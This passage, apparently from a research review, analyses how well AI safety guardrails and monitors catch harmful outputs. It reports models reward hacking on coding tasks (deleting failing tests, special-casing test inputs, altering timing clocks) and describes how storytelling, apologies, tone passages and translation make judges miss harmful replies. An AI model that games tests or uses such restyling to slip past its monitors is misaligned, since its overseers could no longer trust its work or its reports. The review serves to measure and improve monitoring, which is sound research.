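| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Sensitivity, public | Sensitivity, new |
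|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard catch a far smaller share of the new attacks. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its sensitivity was about equally poor on both sets, so almost all of the drop comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

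Young suggests that some guardrails may have trained on the public prompts, but notes that the data cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ in kind, since many present a harmful request as ordinary professional work. On average, the ten guardrails missed 87% of the 28 prompts with a business framing and 74% of the 47 with a research framing, compared with 46% of 401 jailbreaks collected from real use. Either familiarity with the public prompts or the greater difficulty of the new ones would produce this pattern. A researcher would need newly written prompts of the old kinds to separate the two effects.

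## Testing the effect of style and format

Style is easier to isolate than attack type because a researcher can change a reply's style and leave the rest alone. The researcher can rewrite each reply in a set in another style, have people check that the harmful replies are still harmful and the harmless ones still harmless, and compare the monitor's verdicts on the two versions. Any consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the rewriting. This is better than comparing the monitor's sensitivity on unrelated harmful stories and lists, because the stories may also be vaguer, milder or about other subjects.

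### Four judges and three styles

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, ran this experiment on replies from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that includes a set for comparing judges. Three human annotators had labelled each reply harmful or harmless by majority vote. The researchers drew 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies at random. They then had a language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrite each reply three times, as bullet points, in a formal news tone and as a story, with instructions to keep the same keywords and information. People who could not see the original labels labelled the rewrites. Their labels matched the originals for all the bullet-point and story versions and 99% of the news versions.

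The published error rates correspond to these counts:

| Judge | Error | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Misses (of 50) | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| | False alarms (of 50) | 11 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | Misses | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| | False alarms | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | Misses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| | False alarms | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | Misses | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
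| | False alarms | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Storytelling raised the false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36 for HarmBench, from 0.50 to 0.70 for ShieldGemma and from 0.02 to 0.12 for WildGuard. LLaMA Guard's rate fell from 0.04 to 0.02, but its false alarms rose. Bullet points changed each judge's number of misses by at most one. The news tone doubled HarmBench's misses but hardly affected the other judges.

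The human labels recorded only whether a reply was harmful, not how harmful it was. In the paper's example, a numbered list of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes a story about wolves, webs and shadows that mentions the same methods. People may still call the story harmful but find it less useful to a criminal than the list. Storytelling would then have moved some cases closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless, where judges make more errors whatever the style. Ratings on a scale, like the 1-to-5 ratings in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, could have detected this.

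The original replies may also have been unusually easy for three of the judges, which came out after the JailbreakBench set and may have been trained on it or on similar data. But the bullet-point versions were new text too, and they caused no more misses than the originals, so unfamiliar wording alone is probably not the cause.

### Counting the verdicts that changed

Six misses against 18 looks like a large difference, but how strong is the evidence? An ordinary comparison of two proportions assumes 100 separate harmful replies, when there are 50 that the judge saw twice. McNemar's test is the standard one for such pairs. It starts by sorting the harmful replies into four groups:

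| | Caught when restyled | Missed when restyled |
|---|---|---|
| Caught originally | a | b |
| Missed originally | c | d |

The change in sensitivity is (c − b) divided by the number of harmful replies. The test uses only b and c, because replies with the same verdict in both versions are not evidence of which version is harder. If style made no difference, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore twice the probability of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, capped at 1. Evaluators can run the same test on harmless replies to look for a change in specificity.

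Eiras and colleagues published error rates but not b and c. For HarmBench, b must exceed c by 12, and c can be anything from 0 to 6 because the judge originally missed six replies. The p-value therefore ranges from 0.0005 (b = 12, c = 0) to 0.023 (b = 18, c = 6). By the same reasoning, it ranges from 0.002 to 0.15 for ShieldGemma and from 0.06 to 0.13 for WildGuard. LLaMA Guard's three extra false alarms have a p-value of at least 0.25, so they may well be due to chance.

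The experiment made twelve such comparisons of misses, four judges in three styles, and some would look significant by luck. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 significance threshold by twelve, would leave the HarmBench result significant only if c were 0 or 1. The size of the rise in HarmBench's misses is also uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 12 to 36 percentage points if c is 0 and 6 to 42 if c is 6. The paper omits error bars because the judges ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to make their verdicts repeatable, but this doesn't remove the chance variation from drawing 50 replies.

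The evidence that storytelling made the classifiers miss more of these replies is fairly good for HarmBench, suggestive for ShieldGemma and weak for WildGuard. All of it comes from one rewriting model and one small dataset. Publishing b and c would have made the results more informative with no extra work.

Totals can mislead in the same way when researchers check a judge against people. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, had people and GPT-4o label 300 replies. People called 136 unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe, which the paper describes as a 4.6% discrepancy. GPT-4o could have reached that total by catching all 136 and adding 14 false alarms, or by missing 40 and adding 54, which would make its sensitivity 71%.

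### Newer judges and smaller changes

A more cautious way to vary style is to add a fixed passage before or after a reply and leave the reply unchanged. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, did this with 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench. Their eight judges included Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and several general chat models. Some of the added passages, such as reflections on ethics, changed only the tone and made no new claim.

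These tone-only passages reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of any other language-model judge's. On harmful replies, the largest loss of sensitivity came from an ethical reflection at the start. It caused GPT-4o-mini to miss 14 replies it had caught and to catch 5 it had missed, a net loss of 3 points (exact McNemar p = 0.064). Llama Guard 4 newly missed 10 and newly caught 1, also a net loss of 3 points (p = 0.012, or 0.070 after correction for multiple comparisons). A moralizing passage at the end had the opposite effect on Llama Guard 4, which newly caught 16 harmful replies and newly missed none.

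Zhou and colleagues also measured each judge's consistency. DeepSeek-Chat gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of replies when it scored the same text three times. No added passage reversed more than 3.5% of its correct verdicts, so those reversals may be noise. A classifier produced the benchmark's labels, but human annotators checked 145 items, including 100 reversed verdicts, and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90 of those 100.

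The effects of tone here are much smaller than the effect of storytelling on HarmBench. The two experiments used different judges, though, and adding a sentence of commentary changes an output much less than rewriting it completely. Deliberate changes to an output can defeat some judges almost completely.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether ordinary rewording changed the verdicts of six guard models. They counted an answer as unstable if at least one of its paraphrases received the opposite verdict. Fewer than 1% of answers confidently rated safe were unstable, compared with 24% to 83% of those with middling scores, which fits the earlier point that errors cluster near the threshold. Of the answers confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% were unstable, but this group may have been small, since the values include exactly 50%, 60% and 75%.

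Distinctive styles such as legalese and pirate talk had a larger effect than plain paraphrase. Among answers that the 8B version of Granite Guardian confidently rated safe, they raised the unstable share from 0.06% to 18.9%. These figures measure inconsistency, not sensitivity, because nobody labelled the answers as harmful or harmless. A language model did the main check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. Answers with more paraphrases also have more chances to count as unstable.

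### Apologies and pairwise preferences

In many evaluations, a judge chooses which of two replies is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, examined how surface features affect these choices, using 11 judges and 2,303 pairs of replies to safety-related prompts. One feature was an apology at the start of an otherwise unchanged reply.

In the first test, a judge model compared each reply with an apologetic version of the same reply and could declare a tie, which was the correct answer. The net win rate, the share of comparisons the apologetic version won minus the share it lost, was 97% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 83% with GPT-4o and 66% with Llama 3 70B. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, at −2%, and Command R chose the version without the apology more often, at −49%.

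The second test compared replies from two different models and added the apology to one model's replies. The apologizing model's win rate rose by at most 15 points, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and fell by 8 points with Command R as the judge. Effects were smaller here because real replies usually differ in more important ways. A 15-point shift could still reverse the ranking of two similarly safe models.

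Neither number measures a change in sensitivity, because a pairwise preference shows the direction in which a feature moves the judge's assessment but not how many cases cross the threshold for flagging. Suppose a judge flags anything with a harm score above 0.50, and gives every harmful reply 0.90 and its apologetic version 0.88. The judge prefers the apologetic version every time, but it still flags both, so its sensitivity is unchanged. If the scores were 0.51 and 0.49, the preference would be the same but sensitivity would fall from 100% to zero.

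A false citation of an authoritative source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points and never raised it. A closing offer of further help changed it by at most 2 points. Swapping the order of the two replies had the largest effect, shifting the win rate by up to 29 points, but this order effect can't occur when a judge scores one reply at a time.

Agreement with human annotators did not reliably predict robustness. It ranged from 62% to 71% across the judges, and Command R Plus had the lowest agreement even though apologies affected it least. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with the annotators just by looking for apologies.

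### Length

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also had a language model make replies wordier without adding information. This changed win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge. When judges compared a reply with its longer version, several preferred the shorter one, GPT-4 Turbo by a net 25%. Earlier studies had found that judges favour longer answers, but those answers may also have contained more information.

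These results are also preferences, so they are weak evidence about whether judges miss more harm in long replies. The restyling experiment can't separate the effects of length and tone, because storytelling can change both. To test length directly, researchers could rewrite each harmful reply in the same plain style at several lengths and have people label every version. Including a plain version of the same length as the storytelling version would show how much of the storytelling effect is due to length.

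### Language

Translation allows the same paired design. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested their own multilingual guard on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The guard missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi. About 284 of the conversations contain a harmful reply, so it missed roughly 13 in English and 63 in Hindi, a gap too large to be chance. Translation errors could explain some of the gap, because a mistranslated reply may no longer be harmful. The developers used the guard's failures on this benchmark to generate further training data, so its error rates on other text may be higher.

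*OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives F1 scores on the replies in the same benchmark for several widely used guards, three of which are also in *Know Thy Judge*:

| Guard | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 74.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 69.7 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 46.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 51.3 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 43.6 |
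| PolyGuard-Qwen | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 77.2 |

WildGuard has a higher F1 score than LLaMA Guard 3 in English and a much lower one in Arabic. The conversations are the same in each language, so a different share of harmful replies can't explain this. However, F1 doesn't show whether the extra errors are misses or false alarms. For agent transcripts, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that translation changed up to 12.1% of a guard's verdicts.

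Checks against human labels in each language are rarer and smaller. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, compared a GPT-5.2 judge with two human evaluators on 30 replies in each of ten languages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Average kappa was 0.96 in English, 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, and 0.73 in Chinese and Bengali, so agreement did not simply depend on how much text exists in a language.

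Native speakers assessed the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies, and replies in the other six languages were assessed in English using Google Translate. Kappa between people and the judge averages 0.75 for the languages read by native speakers and 0.91 for the translated ones. Translation may hide subtleties on which people and the judge would disagree, but with so few replies the gap could also be due to chance. Most of the tested models refuse most harmful requests, so 30 replies probably include too few harmful ones to estimate sensitivity.

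*IndicSafeEval* (2026) found a kappa of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi, using 100 replies per language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges typically agreed with annotators on more than 85% of replies, but agreement was notably lower in Igbo. A judge can therefore work well in many languages and still fail in one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists several studies that report only pooled reliability figures, which could hide such a failure.

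### Which explanations the data can separate

A change of style might lower a judge's scores for both harmful and harmless replies, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. That would fit the results for HarmBench, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, which missed more harmful replies and raised fewer false alarms when replies were written as stories. Lowering the threshold for stories would then solve the problem, unless the change of style also made the judge worse at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones.

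The published error rates give a rough estimate of each judge's AUROC, if we assume that scores for harmful and harmless replies follow normal curves of equal width. For ShieldGemma the estimate is 0.82 on the original replies and 0.81 on the stories, and for LLaMA Guard it is 0.98 on both. A shift in threshold could therefore explain both judges' results, though the shifts would be in opposite directions. HarmBench's estimated AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.85, which suggests that it also ranks replies less accurately, but with only 50 replies of each kind the drop could be chance. The judges' scores would give a much better estimate than their verdicts.

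The evidence on language is also mixed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested monitors on requests in eleven languages at a fixed threshold. One learned model had misses in some languages and false alarms in others, depending on where its scores fell relative to the threshold. A small guard model showed no such trade-off. In *SEA-Guard* (2026), Google Model Armor's area under the curve was 67.2 for English replies and 48.1 for Burmese ones, and its false positive rate rose from 8.3% to 12.0%. A threshold shift can't explain the lower area under the curve, because that measure doesn't depend on a single threshold.

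Judges may also respond to surface cues, such as an apology, that tend to accompany safe or harmful text. Adding a passage to an unchanged reply tests this, because the harmful content is still there. The judge's instructions affect how much such cues matter. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter grading prompt that told it to ignore tone and framing, the ethical reflection no longer reversed any of its correct verdicts on harmful replies. The restyling experiment is less able to isolate a single cue, because turning a reply into a story changes its vocabulary, order, length and perhaps clarity at once. The rewriting model was told to keep the keywords, so missing keywords are a less likely cause, though still a possible one.

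A judge presumably learns these cues from its training text, so that text is a deeper explanation than the cues themselves. Comparing different judges can't establish this, because they differ in many other ways. PolyGuard-Qwen, which was trained on 17 languages, does much better than WildGuard in Arabic, but it is also a different model. Retraining the same model gives better evidence. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to score paraphrases consistently, which cut the average instability of the 8B LLaMA Guard from 44.5% to 24.7%. The benefit did not fully carry over to new styles. For the 8B Granite Guardian, instability among answers rated confidently safe rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

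Lenin and colleagues traced a shortcut to the training data. In the first version of their English training set, 98% of unsafe replies were harmful from the first word, so a guard could do well by judging the request and ignoring the reply. They tested a guard trained on this set on 332 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe reply to the same request. It flagged only the unsafe reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. A guard that judges only the request would appear perfectly robust to restyling the reply, so a restyling test should include harmless replies to the same requests.

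## Separating the effect of the watched model from the cases it produces

Replacing the model that a monitor watches can change both how the outputs are written and what kinds of misbehavior they contain, whereas restyling a reply changes only its wording. If a monitor catches a smaller share of one model's misbehavior than of another's, that model may write in a way that makes its misbehavior harder to spot, or it may misbehave mostly on tasks where any model's misbehavior would be hard to spot. In the first case, the monitor may need a new threshold or more training for that model. In the second, it has to improve on those tasks whichever model it watches.

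### Comparing models on the same tasks

In an invented example, models A and B each cheat 100 times on coding tasks. The monitor catches 90% of the cheating on short tasks and 50% on long tasks, whichever model did it.

| | Cheating by A | Caught | Cheating by B | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 80 | 72 | 30 | 27 |
| Long tasks | 20 | 10 | 70 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 100 | 62 |

Model B looks 20 points harder to monitor, though the monitor catches the same share of both models' cheating on each kind of task. An evaluator can standardise the comparison by applying the same task mix to both models. If half the cheating is on each kind of task, sensitivity is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% for both, and the gap disappears.

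Now suppose the monitor is also worse at detecting B's cheating, and catches only 80% of it on short tasks and 40% on long ones. Its overall sensitivity to B is then 52%, which is 30 points lower than to A. After standardising, its sensitivity is 60% for B and 70% for A, so 10 points of the gap come from the model and 20 from the task mix. Any mix would give the same 10 points here, because the gap is 10 points on both kinds of task. When the gap varies between tasks, the standardised gap depends on the mix, so it's best to choose the mix before seeing the results.

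Standardising works only where both models misbehave. If only B cheats on some kind of task, there are no cases from A to compare. Since broad strata can hide differences, the strictest version treats each task as its own stratum, keeps only the tasks on which both models cheated, and weights them equally. Even then, A might delete a failing test while B writes code that recognises the test's input, so a gap in sensitivity on the same task can come from what the models did as well as from how they wrote.

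The unstandardised figure is still the right one for some purposes. Someone about to deploy the first version of B needs to know that the monitor will miss 38% of its cheating, even though the monitor would miss as much from any model that cheated on the same tasks.

### Character training and reward hacking

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) provide a real example in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They gave copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, "character training", which teaches a model to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. One principle was never to game an evaluation. The training used documents about the principles, example answers and then reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge rewarded answers that followed the principles.

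The researchers then trained the original model and two character-trained versions on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. One version's constitution assigned the rules, and the other's derived them from American interests. They ran this training three times for each model and discarded one faulty run of the "assigned rules" version. Character training did not stop the models from learning reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task properly.

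The researchers counted hacks using ImpossibleBench, which takes coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. No solution that follows the instructions can pass, so every pass counts as a hack. This is an unusually good reference standard because it doesn't depend on a labeller's opinion. The original model produced 232 hacks on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained programming problems, and 332 on Impossible-SWEbench, which contains bugs from real software projects. The character-trained models together produced 294 and 428, respectively.

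Three monitors, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored each hack from 1 to 10 for signs of misbehavior. They read the whole transcript, including the watched model's commands and their results, once with the model's private reasoning and once without. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to give a 2% false positive rate on honest solutions to the unaltered tasks, which the three watched models had written before learning to hack. There were 187 honest solutions for LiveCodeBench and 596 for SWEbench. Two percent of 187 is fewer than four, so the LiveCodeBench thresholds depend on a few transcripts. Each threshold applied to all three watched models, so the false positive rate for any one of them may differ from 2%.

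On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the monitors caught most hacks, except that Haiku 4.5 without the reasoning caught only 61% of the character-trained models' hacks, compared with 86% of the original model's. On Impossible-SWEbench, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's.

Khursheed and colleagues found that on the 70 Impossible-SWEbench tasks where every model had hacked, each monitor caught the character-trained models' hacks about as often as the original model's, with or without the reasoning. They conclude that the SWEbench gap comes mostly from which tasks each model hacks on. This is good evidence against a large difference in how detectable the models are on those tasks. A small difference could remain, since overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two rates are equal. The hacks may also be obvious on tasks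 that every model hacks on, which would leave little room for a difference to appear.

The same-task comparison does not explain the gap between 61% and 86%, because it covers only SWEbench and the gap is on LiveCodeBench. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap with more than 200 hacks on each side, even allowing for repeated hacks on the same task. However, the "character-trained" figure mostly reflects one model, the "assigned rules" version. After training, it hacked on 52% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and the other version on 13%, which implies that about 210 of the 294 hacks came from the two "assigned rules" training runs. The gap could come from the tasks, from character training in general or from something peculiar to those two runs. Repeating the same-task comparison on LiveCodeBench would at least test whether the tasks are responsible.

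Seeing the reasoning made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7. It helped Haiku 4.5 on LiveCodeBench but lowered its catch rate on SWEbench. Reasoning may make a hack seem legitimate, or make honest work look more suspicious, which would raise the threshold needed for a 2% false positive rate. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models to answer harmful requests phrased as mathematics. The character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. Character training can therefore change how a model writes about its misbehavior, though the same-task comparison found no clear effect on detection.

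All three monitors were Claude models, and Claude models had also written the documents for character training and graded the models' answers. A monitor that is lenient towards text resembling its own could miss more hacks by models trained this way. The SWEbench comparison is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but the researchers did not repeat the monitoring with another company's models.

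### Leniency towards a judge's own family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve. A family effect is the same tendency towards outputs from related models, usually from the same company. In a safety test, either would lower the judge's sensitivity to harmful outputs from its own family and make that family look safer than it is.

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had gpt-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 replies in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Each model then judged all 3,000 replies for psychological safety on a scale from 0 to 5. The Gemini judge gave Gemini's replies an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them an average of 3.16, which looks like a very large effect. The GPT and Claude judges each scored their own replies about 0.12 points lower than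 the other judges did.

But the Gemini judge gave higher scores to all the models. Its average over all the replies was 4.56, compared with 4.05 for the GPT judge and 3.67 for the Claude judge. Since each model wrote a third of the replies, these averages imply that Gemini scored the other models' replies about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did. So only about 0.4 points of the extra score Gemini gave its own replies is specific to those replies.

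By the same calculation, the Claude judge was lenient towards its own replies by more than three quarters of a point, compared with its usual severity. It scored the other models' replies about 0.89 points lower than the other judges did, but its own replies only slightly lower. Keeman and Keeman find no favouritism in the Claude judge because its scores for its own replies were still below the other judges' scores.

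Neither difference proves bias. The judges scored Gemini's replies well below the rest on average, and strict and lenient judges have more room to disagree about poor replies. If Claude's replies were good enough, even a strict judge would have scored them near the top of the scale, so the judges' scores would have differed little.

Gemini also flagged far fewer failures:

| Share of relevant replies flagged as failures | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
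|---|---|---|---|
| Handling a crisis | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Keeping safe boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Giving safe advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

These rates cover replies by all three models, so they are evidence of general leniency, not self-preference. In the paper's most alarming example, a reply to a user at immediate risk of self-harm did not direct the user to any help, yet Gemini gave it full marks for crisis handling. An Anthropic model had written the reply, so Gemini was not favoring its own output.

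A judge that flags fewer replies may be missing failures, or the other judges may be flagging too many. A psychologist who had helped design the test scored 173 of the replies. On boundaries, Gemini scored 0.49 points above the psychologist, while GPT scored 0.64 below and Claude 0.53 below, so by this standard all three judges were wrong by similar amounts. On crisis handling, Gemini was 1.89 points too lenient and the others were much closer, but only about 11 replies were relevant. The judges were also asked whether each conversation contained a crisis. Of the 12 crises the psychologist identified, GPT and Gemini each caught 9 and Claude caught 10, which suggests that Gemini was lenient mainly in grading responses to a crisis rather than in noticing one.

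### A regression that separates the effects

The adjustment above compares how a judge scores models from its own family with how it scores other models, relative to how other judges score them. A regression can make this comparison for all the judges at once. The regression requires a crossed design, in which every judge scores the same replies from every model, so case mix can't explain a difference between judges on a given model.

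Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, used such a regression in a benchmark of child-safety risks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged replies by five models, including their own, to 500 prompts. The regression is

log-odds(judge calls the reply unacceptable) = constant + judge effect + responding-model effect + β × same family

where "same family" is 1 if the judge and the responding model belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The judge effect is a separate number for each judge and absorbs its general strictness. The responding-model effect is a separate number for each model and absorbs how often its replies look unacceptable to judges in general. Statisticians call these fixed effects. What remains for β is any extra leniency or severity that appears when a judge meets its own family.

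Krishna-Kumar and colleagues estimated β at −0.350 from 7,489 individual verdicts. Since e^(−0.350) is about 0.70, the odds that a judge calls a reply unacceptable are about 30% lower when the reply comes from a model in the judge's own family. If the same reduction applies to harmful replies, a judge that would otherwise flag 90% of a model's harmful replies would flag 86% if the model is in its family, and one that would otherwise flag 50% would flag 41%.

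An effect of this size matters more when the models being compared have similar failure rates. Failure rates in the benchmark ranged from 2.3% to 58.0%, and correcting for the same-family term did not change the order of the five models in the regression. The benchmark's final verdict gives Claude Opus 4.6 a weight of 70%, so leniency by that judge could matter more than the average suggests. When the researchers removed that judge from the panel, Claude Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4 a relatively high one.

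In a balanced design with an ordinary score as the outcome, β is the average score judges give their own outputs minus the average they give others' outputs. For Keeman and Keeman's three judges, it is about 0.25 points on the five-point scale. General leniency cancels out because every judge contributes to both averages. A single β can still hide large differences between judges, and it does not account for judges disagreeing more about poor replies.

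A regression can't separate these effects if each model is checked only by its own monitor. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had 12 models check their own outputs for unwarranted inferences about the user. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate, 13.0%, but the highest rate according to a separate judge, 48.7%. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest self-reported rate, 58.2%, compared with 43.1% according to the judge. A plausible reason is that some models label their own inferences much more strictly than others do. The same problem affects a company's report of how rarely its own monitor flags its own model.

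### Why a human reference helps

The same-family term shows that judges disagree in a pattern, not which judge is right. A Claude judge may be too lenient towards Claude, or the other judges may be too harsh on it. Human labels can settle this. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, modelled a judge's score as

judge's score = constant + judge effect + slope × human score + self term + family term

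with a further adjustment for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness or completeness. The human score takes the place of the responding-model effect and accounts for the quality of each output, not just the average quality of each model. Each judge has its own slope, so a judge may react more or less strongly than people do to the same difference in quality. That would help with data like Keeman and Keeman's, where strict and lenient judges probably differ most on bad replies.

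Spiliopoulou and colleagues had people rate more than 5,000 answers and summaries from nine models. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs and those of related models, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs more harshly. The prompts excluded potentially harmful requests, so these results concern quality, not safety.

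To measure the effect on a monitor's sensitivity, evaluators could run the regression only on outputs that people have labelled harmful, with "flagged or not" as the outcome. The same-family term would be the change in the log-odds of catching a harmful output. A second regression on harmless outputs would give the corresponding change for false positives. A judge that is lenient towards its own family should flag fewer of that family's outputs in both sets, whereas one that is only better at reading them should catch more harmful outputs without flagging more harmless ones.

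### Why studies of family effects disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers to general prompts, with no model judging its own answers. One common measure compares how often a judge chooses its own family with how often it chooses others. This measure almost exactly followed the quality of the families' answers, with a correlation of 0.95. By this measure, Qwen seemed strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all. When the researchers instead compared how well each family did with its own judge and with the other judges, Qwen and Yi both had an advantage of 7.6 points with their own judge, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

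That comparison is enough for pairwise choices, where a judge can't favor both answers, but not for safety scores, where a judge can rate every model leniently, as Gemini did.

Awuni and colleagues also found that judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and that accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Familiarity is therefore a likely mechanism, though the researchers treat the result as an association, not proof of cause. If familiarity is the cause, a judge might also favour unrelated models trained on its family's text, and "same family" would be too narrow a category.

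In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) found no detectable self-preference in data from an earlier experiment, in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five tended to choose the model-written text. After fixed effects for writer and judge, a model chose its own text only 1.9 points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, so it rules out a large one for those models and tasks. It included only one pair of models from the same company, so it provides little evidence about family effects. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing an attractive description is quite different from recognising harm.

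The analysis also shows how easily a family effect can appear more certain than it is. When Żatuchin treated each of thousands of choices as independent, self-preference was nearly four standard errors from zero. But the results for each pairing of judge and writer varied about four times as much as independent choices would. A better test reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave an effect at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.14).

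The same caution applies to *CAREBench*. It reports a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the same-family term, but the 7,489 verdicts come from 15 pairings of judge and model, only three of them within a family. Three judges can be matched to three families in six ways, so a reassignment test could not give a p-value below 1/6. The estimate may well be right, but it is much less certain than the published p-value implies.

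Other designs can't detect self-preference even if it exists. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a mental-health benchmark, compared harm labels from a GPT judge and a Gemini judge. The judges agreed on 60.3% of replies by GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those by Gemini 2.5. The paper treats these similar rates as evidence against self-preference, but the rates would also be similar if each judge were equally lenient towards its own family. Agreement rates also don't show which judge gave the more lenient label.

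The other 2026 studies in Żatuchin's survey also have mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answer and nine favoured the other. Guey and Bougault used a program to check the answers and found no self-preference in four model families, though they could not exclude effects below 13 points. Philipp and colleagues, who used physicians as the reference on clinical questions, found family effects of 6.6 and 11.5 points. These studies differ in their tasks, models and controls for quality, so an evaluator can't assume that an effect found in one setting will have the same size or direction in another.

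More data per model would not resolve this, because much of the variation is between pairings of judge and model. Żatuchin estimates that a study with five models and 200 choices per pairing has a 66% chance of detecting a 5-point self-preference. That chance rises to 81% with 1,000 choices per pairing, and to 86% with eight models and 200 choices. Testing a safety monitor on several models from each company would also make it possible to tell self-preference from a family effect.

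## Monitoring agents: kinds of misbehaviour, long transcripts and harmless comparisons

A monitor of an agent has much more to read than a single reply, and the evidence of misbehavior may be one line among thousands. The transcript usually begins with the task, followed by the agent's actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and their results. Some transcripts also include the reasoning the agent writes before it acts.

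Most research on such monitors concerns reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might instead alter the clock that times it. Some studies also cover sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

### One benchmark from many datasets

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) converted eleven public datasets on reward hacking, with 92,761 rows, into a common format. It tested detectors on six of them, excluding transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 5,021 items, each a task with one reply or one agent transcript. The detectors were six inexpensive language models with no extra training. Each model estimated the probability that an item contained reward hacking, and an estimate of 50% or more counted as a flag.

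Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC over all items pooled together, at 0.962. A pooled AUROC can overstate a detector's performance, partly because it compares easy cases from one dataset with easy non-cases from another. Two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long transcripts of agents using tools. The four strongest detectors with results on all six datasets had sensitivity 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower on these two than on the other four.

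Quan and colleagues published these differences but not the sensitivities themselves. Their other figures imply approximately the following values:

| Detector | Sensitivity, other four datasets | Sensitivity, MALT and TRACE | Specificity, other four datasets | Specificity, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 94% | 70% | 98% | 90% |
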